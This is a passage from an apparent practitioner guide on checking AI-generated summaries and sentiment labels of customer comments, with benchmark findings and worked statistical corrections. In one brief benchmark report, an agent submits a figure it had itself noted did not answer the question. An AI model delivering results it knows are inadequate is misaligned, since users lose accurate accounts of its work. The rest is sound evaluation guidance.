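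Which? picked its examples, so they can't show how often this happens. It isn't inevitable, though, because Google's overview of the same Cape Verde hotel mentioned outbreaks of illness. The retailer can also copy Tripadvisor's safeguard by checking every comment separately for dangerous problems, which doesn't depend on those problems being common.

It is less clear whether summaries are generally too positive. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared Tripadvisor's summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with middling or poor ratings and hotels with few reviews.

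Part of that gap may come from the way they measured it. Quan and Shen used VADER, a word-list program, and they name this as a limitation. VADER converts a text's total points, x, to a score:

score = x ÷ √(x² + 15)

A short review with two positive words worth 2 points each has a total of 4 and scores 0.72. A summary with five such words has a total of 10 and scores 0.93, though each word is equally positive. A summary that fairly lists everything guests liked could therefore score higher than the average review. The same effect could widen the gap at middling hotels, where slightly more praise than criticism can produce a high score. The direction of the finding fits what Which? saw and the way browser summaries of news articles soften anger, but the size of the gap is not reliable.

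Slanted summaries can also affect what customers expect. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier*, reports on a study by Yujie Wang and colleagues in the August 2026 issue of *Tourism Management*. The Chinese travel site Ctrip introduced AI summaries in different cities at different times from late 2023. The researchers used reviews from five cities to compare hotels that already had summaries with hotels that did not yet have them. After the summaries appeared, guests' ratings fell and became more spread out.

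In a separate randomised experiment, people who saw positively slanted summaries expected more from their trip, though the slant had little effect on expectations about objective matters such as distance. To explain the lower ratings, the researchers propose that guests compare a stay with what they expected, so a flattering summary can lead to disappointment even if the hotel hasn't changed. This is plausible, but the two results together don't prove it, because the experiment tested the effect of slanted summaries on expectations, and ratings could have fallen after the rollout for other reasons.

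Nordqvist also describes a study of Tripadvisor in Singapore, which estimated that the number of new reviews fell by 27.5% after AI summaries appeared. The people who still wrote reviews gave slightly lower ratings and more detail. A retailer that publishes summaries on its product pages may therefore change the comments it receives, making comparisons with earlier quarters less reliable.

Most of these problems would not show up in sales figures. Wayfair tested its summaries on live product pages for three weeks, and Boytsov and colleagues report that the add-to-basket rate rose by 0.3% and purchases by 0.5%. They didn't report returns or later complaints, which could show whether the summaries had misled customers.

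### Letting an AI agent run the whole analysis

Many current tools do more than summarise. A data agent is a program in which a language model plans an analysis, runs its own database queries and writes a report. It can label and count comments, so it could in principle avoid the problems with merged notes.

In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on data they had generated for three invented businesses, so they knew every correct answer. The agents had to answer 58 questions by analysing an online clothing shop's reviews, a travel agency's advertising images and a software company's support documents. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, which sells the AI operations that the agents used.

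The clothing shop closely resembles the retailer. It sells 20 products, but the data has no column identifying the product reviewed, and customers use nicknames that sometimes fit more than one. Half of the reviews contain only phrases such as "works as expected". Two products develop holes during the two years, and a shipping delay then lowers every product's ratings. The delay begins while the ratings of one faulty product are still recovering, so an agent that blames every drop in ratings on the product will recommend the wrong fix.

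Three language models graded each answer 0, 1, 2 or 5 points, and the middle grade counted. The best combination of model and agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Snowflake's own agent, averaged 0.82 of the available points across the three businesses. It scored 0.97 on the clothing reviews, at an average cost of $4.50 per run. The weakest of the five combinations averaged 0.67. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the three graders gave the same grade only 67% of the time and nobody has yet compared their grades with a person's.

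The breakdown of errors is more useful to the retailer than the ranking. Kłeczek and colleagues traced each imperfect answer from four of the combinations to the first step that went wrong.

| What went wrong | Share of lost points |
|---|---|
| The agent misread what the question required | 51.5% |
| It used keywords or another fixed rule where the text needed reading | 22.8% |
| It used an AI operation incorrectly | 13.5% |
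| It misread the material itself | 6.3% |
| An AI operation gave a wrong result despite correct use | 2.5% |
| A wrong calculation or a wrong conclusion from correct facts | 3.5% |

Avoiding or misusing the AI operations therefore accounted for 36.3% of the lost points, while wrong results from those operations accounted for only 2.5%. A few wrong labels among thousands may not change an average or a ranking enough to lose points, so the 2.5% figure doesn't show how many of the row-by-row labels were wrong. The generated reviews were also probably clearer than real ones. The results do suggest that when a report is wrong, the retailer should check how the agent set up the analysis before blaming the model that read the comments.

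Some of the misread questions were very simple. For one, the agent had to compare sales during the months when a product's fault peaked with sales in the same months a year later. In one of three attempts, it correctly identified the peak as June to September but then compared sales from April to September. It used the right months in the other two, so a user who tried it once might have seen either answer.

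The keyword errors are easy to reproduce with the retailer's data. An agent asked to find refund requests might search for the word "refund", because this takes little time and compute. It would miss "I'd like my money back" and include "I don't want a refund". In the test, one question included an explicit instruction to match support tickets to documents by meaning. In all four combinations, the agents matched reference codes and keywords instead, and missed documents about a similar product with a plausible title.

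The questions came in a single brief, so an agent could reuse one result in several answers. Kłeczek and colleagues found that answers that inherited an error from another answer accounted for 29% of the lost points, or 42.2% including the original errors behind them. Each original error spoiled about two further answers on average.

In one run, an agent had to group the travel agency's images by subject. It looked at a single image, wrote a list of twelve general labels and sorted every image into them. The list missed at least two of the six real subjects. Four later answers, which covered visitors' interests, budgets and creative strategy, used the same groups and failed for the same reason. Another agent described every image first and worked out the groups from the descriptions. None of its three runs had a chain of errors that began with the grouping question.

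Errors don't always spread, because a later question may need only the correct part of an earlier result, or the agent may work out the groups again. But the retailer should spend most of its checking time on the results that everything else depends on, which for comments means the list of complaint categories. If the list has no category for safety, the counts, rankings and recommendations will all leave out the overheating charger.

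Company data that contains no comments is also difficult for agents. *ARGO-BENCH* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 210 tasks using the records of a simulated food delivery company, which filled 235 tables. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 34.8% of the tasks and averaging 59.5 points out of 100. In many of the failures, models applied sound methods to the wrong records or measured the wrong quantity. One task needed the number of location reports that couriers' phones had sent. The phones reported every half hour, but the database kept only the hourly reports, and 46 of 47 completed runs gave the wrong monthly counts. GPT-6 Astra submitted its figure even though it had detected the gap and recorded that the figure didn't settle the question.

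A formula correctly adds up whatever data the user selects, so the retailer still has to decide what to count. Its managers asked how many customers were unhappy, which is slightly different from how many comments were negative.

### Label, count, then describe

The most dependable way to summarise a column of comments is to label and count them first, as Anchor and Williams did with a pet shop's products, and then have the model describe the counts in prose. Each step is easier to check than a single summary of all the comments.

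*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on film reviews. About 40% of the films had critics who directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. Summaries of such reviews often suggest agreement where there is none. The researchers had a model extract each critic's opinion of seven aspects, then used a calculation to find the set of verdicts that conflicted least with the critics as a whole. A model then wrote the text but did not choose which opinions to include.

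Some strong models, including GPT-5, did about as well when they combined the opinions themselves, but others did much worse. With the calculation done separately, even weaker models performed consistently. This consistency is valuable because the retailer may switch models or have no say in which one its software uses. The retailer doesn't need the compromise step, though, because if 60 customers like the new packaging and 40 hate it, the managers should see both numbers.

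To set up the categories, the retailer starts with its written rule for what counts as negative. It then draws 300 comments at random and asks the model to suggest problem categories. Someone who handles complaints edits the list, removes overlaps, and adds "heat, smoke or injury" whether or not it came up in the sample. The list also needs an "other" category.

The model labels every comment by filling in a yes-or-no column for "negative" and one for each category, because a single comment can report both a late parcel and a faulty lamp. The retailer checks that all 10,000 rows have labels before going further.

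**Count with formulas.** If column C shows whether a comment is negative and column D whether it reports a delivery problem, then

=COUNTIFS(C2:C10001,"yes",D2:D10001,"yes")

gives the number of negative comments about delivery. Suppose the tool marks 1,800 comments as negative, as in the earlier example, and the formulas produce this table:

| Problem | Comments | Share of negative comments | Share of all comments |
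|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 720 | 40% | 7.2% |
| Faulty product | 540 | 30% | 5.4% |
| Refunds and returns | 450 | 25% | 4.5% |
| Staff and advice | 270 | 15% | 2.7% |
| Heat, smoke or injury | 18 | 1% | 0.18% |

The rows add up to 1,998 because some comments report more than one problem. A second formula counts the different customer numbers beside the 1,800 negative comments. A result of 1,560 would be the tool's count of unhappy customers. This count includes only customers who left a comment, and those with a complaint may be more likely than others to write.

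Readers can use the table to check sentences that a whole-column summary might have produced. "Most customers were unhappy with delivery" is false, since only 7.2% of comments report a delivery problem. "Most complaints were about delivery" is also false, since only 40% were. "Delivery was the most common complaint" is true of these labels. The three sentences sound alike, and a manager who read the first might spend a lot of money on a new courier.

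**Let the model describe the table.** The model now receives the table, the number of customers and a few comments drawn at random from each category. The 10,000 comments stay out of the prompt. The instruction might read: "Describe these results in one paragraph for managers. Use only the figures given. Don't write 'most' unless the share is above 50%. Don't suggest causes. Always report the heat, smoke or injury figure, however small." A good answer would be:

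"Of 10,000 comments, 1,800 (18%) reported a problem. Delivery was the most common problem (720 comments), followed by faulty products (540) and refunds or returns (450). Eighteen comments mentioned heat, smoke or injury."

Checking the paragraph takes a couple of minutes, because every number in it should match a figure the model received. The model can still make mistakes, such as calling 40% "nearly half" or presenting a random quotation as typical, but the reader can spot them using the table beside the paragraph.

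Mistakes in the labels carry over into the counts, and they can change a ranking if they are more common for some kinds of complaint than for others. Suppose the tool finds 90% of complaints about faulty products but only 60% of those about refunds, because customers tend to ask politely for their money. Ignoring false alarms, the true numbers would be 600 for faulty products and 750 for refunds, so refunds would be the bigger problem despite coming third in the table. The retailer shouldn't rely heavily on a ranking until it knows how often the tool misses each kind of complaint.

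Someone should read the comments in small categories rather than rely on a percentage. They might find that 13 of the 18 comments about heat, smoke or injury concern the same charger. They should also search the whole column for words such as "hot", "burn" and "smoke", in case the model missed any relevant comments. A keyword search is a poor substitute for reading the comments, as the agents' errors show, but it works well as an extra check because it can only add comments for someone to look at.

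A whole-column summary is still useful for finding what the categories missed. The retailer can run one on the comments labelled "other", which might number only a few hundred. If the summary mentions desks without screws, the retailer can add a category for them, label the column again and count the comments in that category.

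## Checking sentiment labels against a hand-labelled sample

The retailer needs people to label a random sample of comments so that it can compare their labels with the tool's. Glancing at a few of the tool's labels won't show whether the thousands of others behind the managers' table are right. The retailer can also use the sample to measure how far off the tool's total is and correct it.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

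In a random sample, every comment has the same chance of selection. The retailer can put =RAND() beside each comment, paste the results back as plain values so they stop changing, sort the rows by these numbers and take the first 600. The first 600 rows of the original export might test the tool on only one product or week.

Two people then label all 600 comments under the written rule, working separately and without seeing the tool's answers. Someone who sees "not negative" beside a borderline comment may accept that label, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is. At 20 seconds a comment, the job takes each person about three hours and 20 minutes.

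Next they calculate their agreement with the kappa formula given earlier, then settle their disputes by discussion or by asking a third colleague, still without looking at the tool's labels. The disputed comments stay in the sample.

The retailer uses 200 of the 600 comments to improve its prompt and puts the other 400 aside until the prompt is final. Suppose it tries ten prompts that are all 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 93% on the 200 comments by luck. A score on the unseen 400 doesn't have this problem. But if the tool fails that test and the retailer rewrites the prompt to fix the mistakes it found, the 400 are no longer unseen and the next test needs new comments.

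### A worked example

Suppose people mark 80 of the 400 unseen comments as negative. The tool marks 68 of those 80 as negative, along with 24 of the other 320.

| | Tool: negative | Tool: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: negative | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| People: not negative | 24 | 296 | 320 |
| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

This layout is called a confusion matrix, and every common measure of the tool comes from it. One of these measures, specificity, is the share of non-negative comments that the tool correctly leaves unmarked.

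| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 364 ÷ 400 | 91% | 88% to 93% |
| Recall | 68 ÷ 80 | 85% | 76% to 91% |
| Precision | 68 ÷ 92 | 74% | 64% to 82% |
| Specificity | 296 ÷ 320 | 92.5% | 89% to 95% |

Kappa between the tool's labels and the labels people settled on is 0.73. As in the report's first example, a tool that marked no comments as negative would already be 80% accurate. About a quarter of the comments the tool marked as negative are not negative according to the people's labels.

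The intervals allow for the luck of the draw. If the retailer drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true figure for the whole column. The ones in the table use Wilson's formula, which copes better than the simplest method with small samples and with shares near 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of comments used to calculate that share, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

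The interval for recall is much wider than the one for accuracy because n is 80 rather than 400. If the retailer's pass mark was a recall of at least 80%, it still can't tell whether the labels passed, because the true figure could easily be 77%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 200 negative comments, and so a sample of about 1,000. A retailer with a million comments would need about the same sample, because the size of the whole column hardly affects the interval.

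None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty in the staff's own labels. If 20 of the 400 comments were still ambiguous after discussion, and the staff had labelled ten of them negative, counting all 20 as negative and then none of them, as suggested earlier, would give a negative share between 17.5% and 22.5%, before sampling error.

### Why the tool's total is wrong

The tool marked 92 of the 400 comments as negative, or 23%, when the true figure was 20%, because its 24 false alarms outnumbered its 12 misses. Suppose it also marks 23% of the full column of 10,000 comments as negative. With the usual interval for a share of that many comments, a chart might show "23%, plus or minus 0.8", a range that leaves out the true figure. Labelling more comments with the same tool would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

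Epidemiologists have long had the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers as right or wrong. It works equally well for negative comments:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

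For the retailer this is (0.23 + 0.925 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.925 − 1), or 0.155 ÷ 0.775, which gives 20%.

The formula comes from running the tool's errors forwards. The tool marks 85% of the truly negative comments and 7.5% of the rest, so

reported share = 0.775 × true share + 0.075

This line explains why the tool reports too many negative comments when their true share is below a third and too few when it is above. It can therefore overcount complaints about a popular lamp and undercount those about an unpopular desk.

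It also explains why reported differences are smaller than true ones, as with the monthly rise earlier. If 15% of lamp comments and 25% of desk comments are truly negative, the tool reports 19.1% and 26.9%, so a true gap of 10 points is reported as 7.75.

Precision depends heavily on how common negative comments are. Suppose the retailer fixes its delivery problems and the true negative share falls to 5%. With the same error rates, the tool correctly marks 4.25% of all comments as negative and wrongly marks another 7.125% as negative, so its precision falls from 74% to about 37%. It reports 11.4% negative, more than double the true share. Its accuracy rises slightly, to 92%, so anyone tracking only accuracy would think the tool had improved. A vendor's precision figure is therefore a poor guide to precision on the retailer's data unless the vendor's test had about the same share of negative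 comments.

The correction has its own uncertainty, because recall and specificity are estimates from a sample. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range of about 16% to 24% for the retailer's corrected share of 20%. If the tool reports less than 7.5% negative, the corrected share will be below zero, which the retailer can read as "too few to measure with this tool".

### Getting more from the same sample

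That range is hardly narrower than the one the retailer would get from the hand-labelled sample alone. People marked 80 of the 400 comments as negative, which gives 20% plus or minus 3.9 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the sample only to measure the tool's error rates. It ignores the share of comments that people marked negative, which is useful because the sample was random.

Prediction-powered inference uses both the AI's labels and the hand-labelled sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for many kinds of scientific data, but estimating a simple share takes only four steps.

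1. Calculate the share of the whole column that the tool marks as negative: 23%.
2. In the hand-labelled sample, subtract the people's share from the tool's: 23% − 20% = 3 points.
3. Subtract that difference from the tool's total: 23% − 3 points = 20%.
4. Calculate the interval from two sources of uncertainty, which are how much the tool's errors vary from comment to comment and how many comments are in the column.

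In the fourth step, each false alarm counts as +1, each miss as −1 and each correct label as 0. The variance of those numbers in the sample is 0.0891, and the variance of the tool's labels across the column is 0.1771. The interval is therefore

20% ± 1.96 × √(0.0891/400 + 0.1771/10,000), or 20% ± 3.0 points.

Without the tool's labels, the staff would have had to label about 665 comments by hand to do as well, about 265 more than they did.

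The method helps because the full column can show when a sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the tool had marked 24% of the column but only 23% of the sample, the sample probably had slightly too few complaints, and the estimate would rise to 21%.

A bad tool can make the interval wider than it would be with hand labels alone. With a true share of 20%, that happens once the tool mislabels more than about 16% of comments, assuming its false alarms and misses are equally common. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a setting for how much weight the tool's labels get. If those labels are poor, the weight falls towards zero and the result relies mainly on the hand labels. For the retailer's tool, the best weight is about 0.67, which narrows the interval to 2.7 points either side.

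| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's raw total | 23% | ±0.8 points | The tool's errors cancel out |
| Hand labels only | 20% | ±3.9 points | The sample is random |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | ±3.8 points | Recall and specificity are the same in the sample and the column |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±3.0 points | The sample is random and comes from this column |
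| The same, with tuned weight | 20% | ±2.7 points | As above |

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer because they assume different things about the hand-labelled sample, and both sides are right under their own assumptions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays correct when the share of negative comments in the new data differs from the share in the hand-labelled sample.

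Suppose that next quarter the true share falls to 5%, the tool reports 11.4%, and the retailer reuses last quarter's hand labels to save time. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 5%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last quarter's 3 points and gives 8.4%, which is 3.4 points too high. With a new random sample from the new quarter, prediction-powered inference would be right again and have a narrower interval than Rogan-Gladen.

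Rogan-Gladen also depends on the tool's error rates staying the same, which may not hold either. If the retailer has fixed its worst problems, the remaining complaints may be milder and harder to spot. If recall fell from 85% to 60%, the tool would report 10.1%, and the formula with the old recall would return 3.4% instead of the true 5%. Nobody could detect this error from the tool's output. For any figure that matters, it is safest to label a new random sample and use prediction-powered inference. Where that's impossible, Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates is a reasonable stopgap.

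### Comparing two products

Comparing products is riskier than reporting an overall total, because the tool may make different mistakes on each product. Suppose 20% of lamp comments and 25% of desk comments are negative. The tool finds 85% of the negative lamp comments but only 60% of the negative desk comments, perhaps because desk buyers describe missing parts without sounding annoyed. For both products, it also wrongly labels 7.5% of the other comments as negative. It would therefore report 23% negative comments for lamps and about 21% for desks, reversing the true order.

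| | Lamps | Desks |
|---|---|---|
| True share negative | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Tool's raw share | 23.0% | 20.6% |
| Corrected with the lamps' error rates | 20.0% | 16.9% |
| Corrected with each product's own rates | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The raw figures rank the wrong product first, and correcting both with the lamps' error rates widens its lead from 2.4 points to 3.1.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used real data to compare two models' answers to biology questions, with a third model, Mistral Large, marking them. The better model was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the marks put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval well below zero. Using each model's own error rates removed this false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference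 with separate hand labels for each model correctly put the better model ahead, although its estimate of 14.9 points was much too high.

Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, before trusting any correction. J is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The retailer's tool has a much higher J of 0.775 on its sample. In the desk example, though, J is 0.775 for lamps and 0.525 for desks, a large enough difference that the products can't share a correction.

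A similar J for both products is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the differences in J were small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap of 8.9 points with the same marking model. The retailer also needs many hand labels to detect unequal error rates. With 80 negative comments per product, two recalls would have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance.

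If a decision depends on comparing sentiment about lamps and desks, the retailer should draw a separate random sample for each product and treat the two as tied when the corrected gap is small.

### Testing for rare complaints

To meet the retailer's pass mark for urgent complaints, the tool had to flag no more than 600 comments and catch at least 80% of the urgent ones. One formula is enough to check the 600-comment limit, but the catch rate is very hard to check with an ordinary random sample. If 100 of the 10,000 comments are urgent, a sample of 400 will contain about four. Even if the tool catches all four, the confidence interval for its recall runs from 51% to 100%.

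A random sample would need about 5,000 comments, half the column, to include 50 urgent ones. If a tool caught 45 of those 50, the confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 79% to 96%, which narrowly wouldn't be enough to show that it catches at least 80% of urgent comments.

The retailer can do better by sampling more heavily where urgent comments are likely. It splits the comments into three groups, samples at random within each, and weights each labelled comment by the number of comments it represents. Suppose staff label 1,000 comments this way.

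| Group | Comments | Labelled | Each stands for | Urgent ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 600 | 200 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| Unflagged, with a word such as "hot" or "smoke" | 400 | 200 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| All other comments | 9,000 | 600 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The tool flagged 81 of an estimated 97 urgent comments, so its recall is about 84%. Without the weights, the retailer would conclude that 3.5% of all comments were urgent, instead of about 1%, and that recall was 77%.

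The zero in the last row is uncertain, because when a random sample of n comments contains no urgent ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 3/600, or 0.5%, which would mean 45 more urgent complaints among the 9,000. Recall would then be only 57%. Extra sampling helps find a tool's mistakes, but it can't prove that almost none are left. If a missed complaint could mean a fire, the retailer should read every comment in the second group and keep some other safeguard for the third.

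Reweighting only works if every comment had a known chance of selection above zero. Some researchers label only the comments with the lowest model confidence. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives comments the model got wrong with high confidence no chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by favouring comments where a second program predicts an error and mixing in 10% uniform random sampling. The retailer should save each comment's selection chance beside it, because nobody can work it out later.

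### How the choice of model and prompt changes the answer

A manager who hopes that new packaging has reduced complaints could label the comments with five prompts and two models, then report only the version that shows a fall. Each version might look reasonable by itself. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that come from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them.

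They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, including sentiment and political topics, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 possible findings, such as whether one group of texts contained more of some label than another. For each, they compared the result from the model's labels with the result from human labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. (A difference is significant, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.)

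The best models gave the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. These figures average the error rates for cases with and without a true difference. GPT-4o, for example, produced a false difference in 26% of cases where there was none. Where there was a difference, it missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

Someone determined to mislead could produce wrong results much more often by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of findings with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a false difference was possible in 70% of cases.

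Accurate labels made wrong conclusions less likely but didn't prevent them. In one task, the conclusions were wrong 16% of the time even though the labels had an F1 of 0.96. A tool that makes more errors on one group than another can explain this. With 5,000 comments on each of two products, a 1.7-point gap in complaint rates is enough to be statistically significant, and a tool can easily create that gap by missing slightly more complaints about one product.

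The retailer's risk may be lower than 31%. The newest models in the study are now well behind the best. The researchers also counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels fell just on one side of the 5% line and the model's just on the other, even when the two estimates were nearly the same. False differences were most common close to that line, reaching nearly 70%. But errors were still common far from the line, and the researchers dropped texts that human labellers disagreed on, so real comments may be harder to label.

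The findings on hand labels are less favourable to the corrections described above. With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels raised it to between 30% and 38%. Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference lowered it, one of them to about the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

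This seems to conflict with the claim in *PPI++* that tuned intervals always improve on hand labels alone, partly because the tasks differ. The retailer's example estimates a single share with a fairly accurate tool, which gives a modest gain. Baumann and colleagues averaged over many comparisons between groups, including tasks that models did badly. For a comparison, the retailer should also calculate the result from the hand labels alone. If that disagrees with the corrected figure, the retailer needs more hand labels before anyone acts on the result.

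To avoid choosing a convenient answer, the retailer picks its model and prompt using the 200 practice comments, writes down both and the comparison it plans to make, and only then labels the full column. If it tries other versions afterwards, it reports all of them, because a fall in complaints that appears under only one prompt out of five is weak evidence that the packaging worked.

### When a model can replace a human reader

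A kappa of 0.73 isn't enough to decide whether staff can stop labelling comments by hand, because two careful people may agree no better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the tool with each person in turn. At least three people must label the same comments, usually 50 to 100 of them, so the retailer would need a third reader for part of its sample.

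The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the tool agree with the others. Suppose Asha, Ben and the tool mark a comment as negative, but Carol doesn't. When the test leaves Carol out, the tool agrees with both Asha and Ben, and Carol agrees with neither, so the tool wins. When it leaves Asha out, she and the tool both agree with Ben but not with Carol, so they tie.

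Over 100 comments, the tool might do better than Carol on 6, worse on 12 and tie on 82. Carol would then lead by 0.06, but the tool can still beat her because the test gives it an allowance for being cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for casual online workers, 0.15 for trained staff and 0.2 for experts. Carol's lead is far enough below the 0.15 for trained staff that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The tool passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for making several comparisons.

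Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten collections, and for nine of the collections at least one model passed. One collection, which covers sentiment towards four aspects of a restaurant, closely resembles the retailer's task. On that collection, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each beat nine of the ten online workers, while a small Mistral model beat only one.

A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to label every comment. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label and measures whether agreement falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth, so agreement of 0.72 could fall to about 0.69. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of the pairings, or 47% when each used its best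 prompt, and the result depended mostly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Either test can pass a bad tool. Careless readers make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues insist that users report how well the readers agree. Omar and colleagues recommend their version only where that agreement is at least 0.2, which is still low. If all three readers misunderstand the written rule in the same way, a tool that makes the same mistake will score better.

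When some labels are rare, a tool can also pass by giving the common ones almost every time. In one collection of summaries rated from one to five, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The small Mistral model passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings overall barely tracked the human ones. A tool that never flagged an urgent complaint would agree with the retailer's staff on about 99% of comments and could pass easily. The 2025 test has an adjusted version for unevenly distributed labels, but for urgent complaints the retailer should check recall directly.

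A pass also doesn't show whether the total is right. The test measures agreement one comment at a time, and a tool can agree with people as often as they agree with each other while still erring more often towards "negative". Baumann and colleagues found that models which passed the 2025 test could still produce wrong conclusions about groups. A retailer whose tool passes can reasonably let it label the other 9,400 comments, but still needs the hand-labelled sample to correct the count.

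## Checking summaries claim by claim

The retailer can check a sentiment label by comparing it with a reference label. A summary has no single correct wording, because two careful people could describe the same ticket accurately in different words. To check a summary, the retailer can split it into single claims and compare each one with the source.

### Checking one ticket summary

The check takes four steps.

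1. Split the summary into claims that could each be true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the ticket that comes closest to supporting it.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or absent.
4. Read the whole ticket and list anything important that the summary leaves out.

In an invented ticket, a customer writes: "My new kettle leaks from the base. I've used it twice. This morning there was water around the plug." The agent replies that the seal may be the cause and offers a replacement or a refund. The customer asks for a replacement if it can arrive before they move house on the 14th, and a refund if it can't. The agent ends with "I'll ask the warehouse whether we can do that."

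A model then writes this summary:

"The customer's new kettle leaks from the base because of a faulty seal. They have used it three times and sent a photo of the leak. They want a replacement before they move house on the 14th. The agent has promised to deliver one by then."

| Claim | Closest passage in the ticket | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is new | "My new kettle" | Supported |
| It leaks from the base | "leaks from the base" | Supported |
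| A faulty seal causes the leak | The agent thinks it may be the seal | Absent (overstated) |
| The customer has used it three times | "I've used it twice" | Contradicted |
| The customer sent a photo | None | Absent |
| The customer wants a replacement before the 14th | The customer asks for one | Supported |
| The customer moves house on the 14th | The customer mentions the move | Supported |
| The agent has promised delivery by then | "I'll ask the warehouse" | Absent (overstated) |

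The ticket supports only four of the eight claims, and three of the four sentences contain an error.

The claims about the seal and the promise are the hardest to mark, because the ticket contains something similar but weaker. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, has strict rules for such cases. Only the quoted passage counts as evidence, so a checker who knows that kettles often leak at the seal must ignore that knowledge. If the passage contradicts any part of a claim, the whole claim counts as contradicted. A checker who can't decide between two marks chooses the one that gives the claim less credit.

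The same rules separate claims that overstate the source from claims that add something new. The retailer should record which type it finds, because the remedies may differ. If claims are overstated, the instruction may need to tell the model to keep words such as "may". A photo mentioned only in the summary might come from a form with a box for attachments.

A list of error types also helps people who are new to checking summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten, including some that are easy to overlook, such as events in the wrong order, invented causes and two separate facts merged into one.

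In the fourth step, the checker finds two omissions. The summary doesn't mention that the customer's second choice was a refund, or that there was water around the plug, which is the most urgent fact in the ticket. Someone could correct all four faulty claims and still not send the kettle's owner a safety warning. The checker should list the ticket's important points before rereading the summary, because the summary could influence what seems important.

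### Why an overall impression is a poor check

Checking each claim in a summary against the ticket takes longer than giving one verdict on the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people who give a single verdict pass a summary only if the source supports every sentence.

The researchers used four collections of texts, mostly summaries, in which each text had one human verdict. Five fairly small open models judged every sentence separately, and the researchers combined those judgements into two scores. The strict score was 1 if every sentence passed and 0 otherwise. The average score was the share of sentences that passed, so a three-sentence summary with one error had a strict score of 0 and an average score of 0.67. If people were applying the strict rule, their verdicts should have followed the strict score more closely than the average score,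 provided the models judged sentences accurately enough. The researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand to check the models' accuracy.

The human verdicts followed the average more closely for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right.

In one collection, which consists mainly of two-sentence answers to questions, all five models flagged a sentence in 40% of the texts that people had passed as faithful. A manual review of 25 of these texts found that 22 of the 28 flagged sentences were unfaithful and six were unclear, so at least 19 of the texts contained an error. If these 25 texts are typical, about 30% of the texts that people passed in that collection contain an error.

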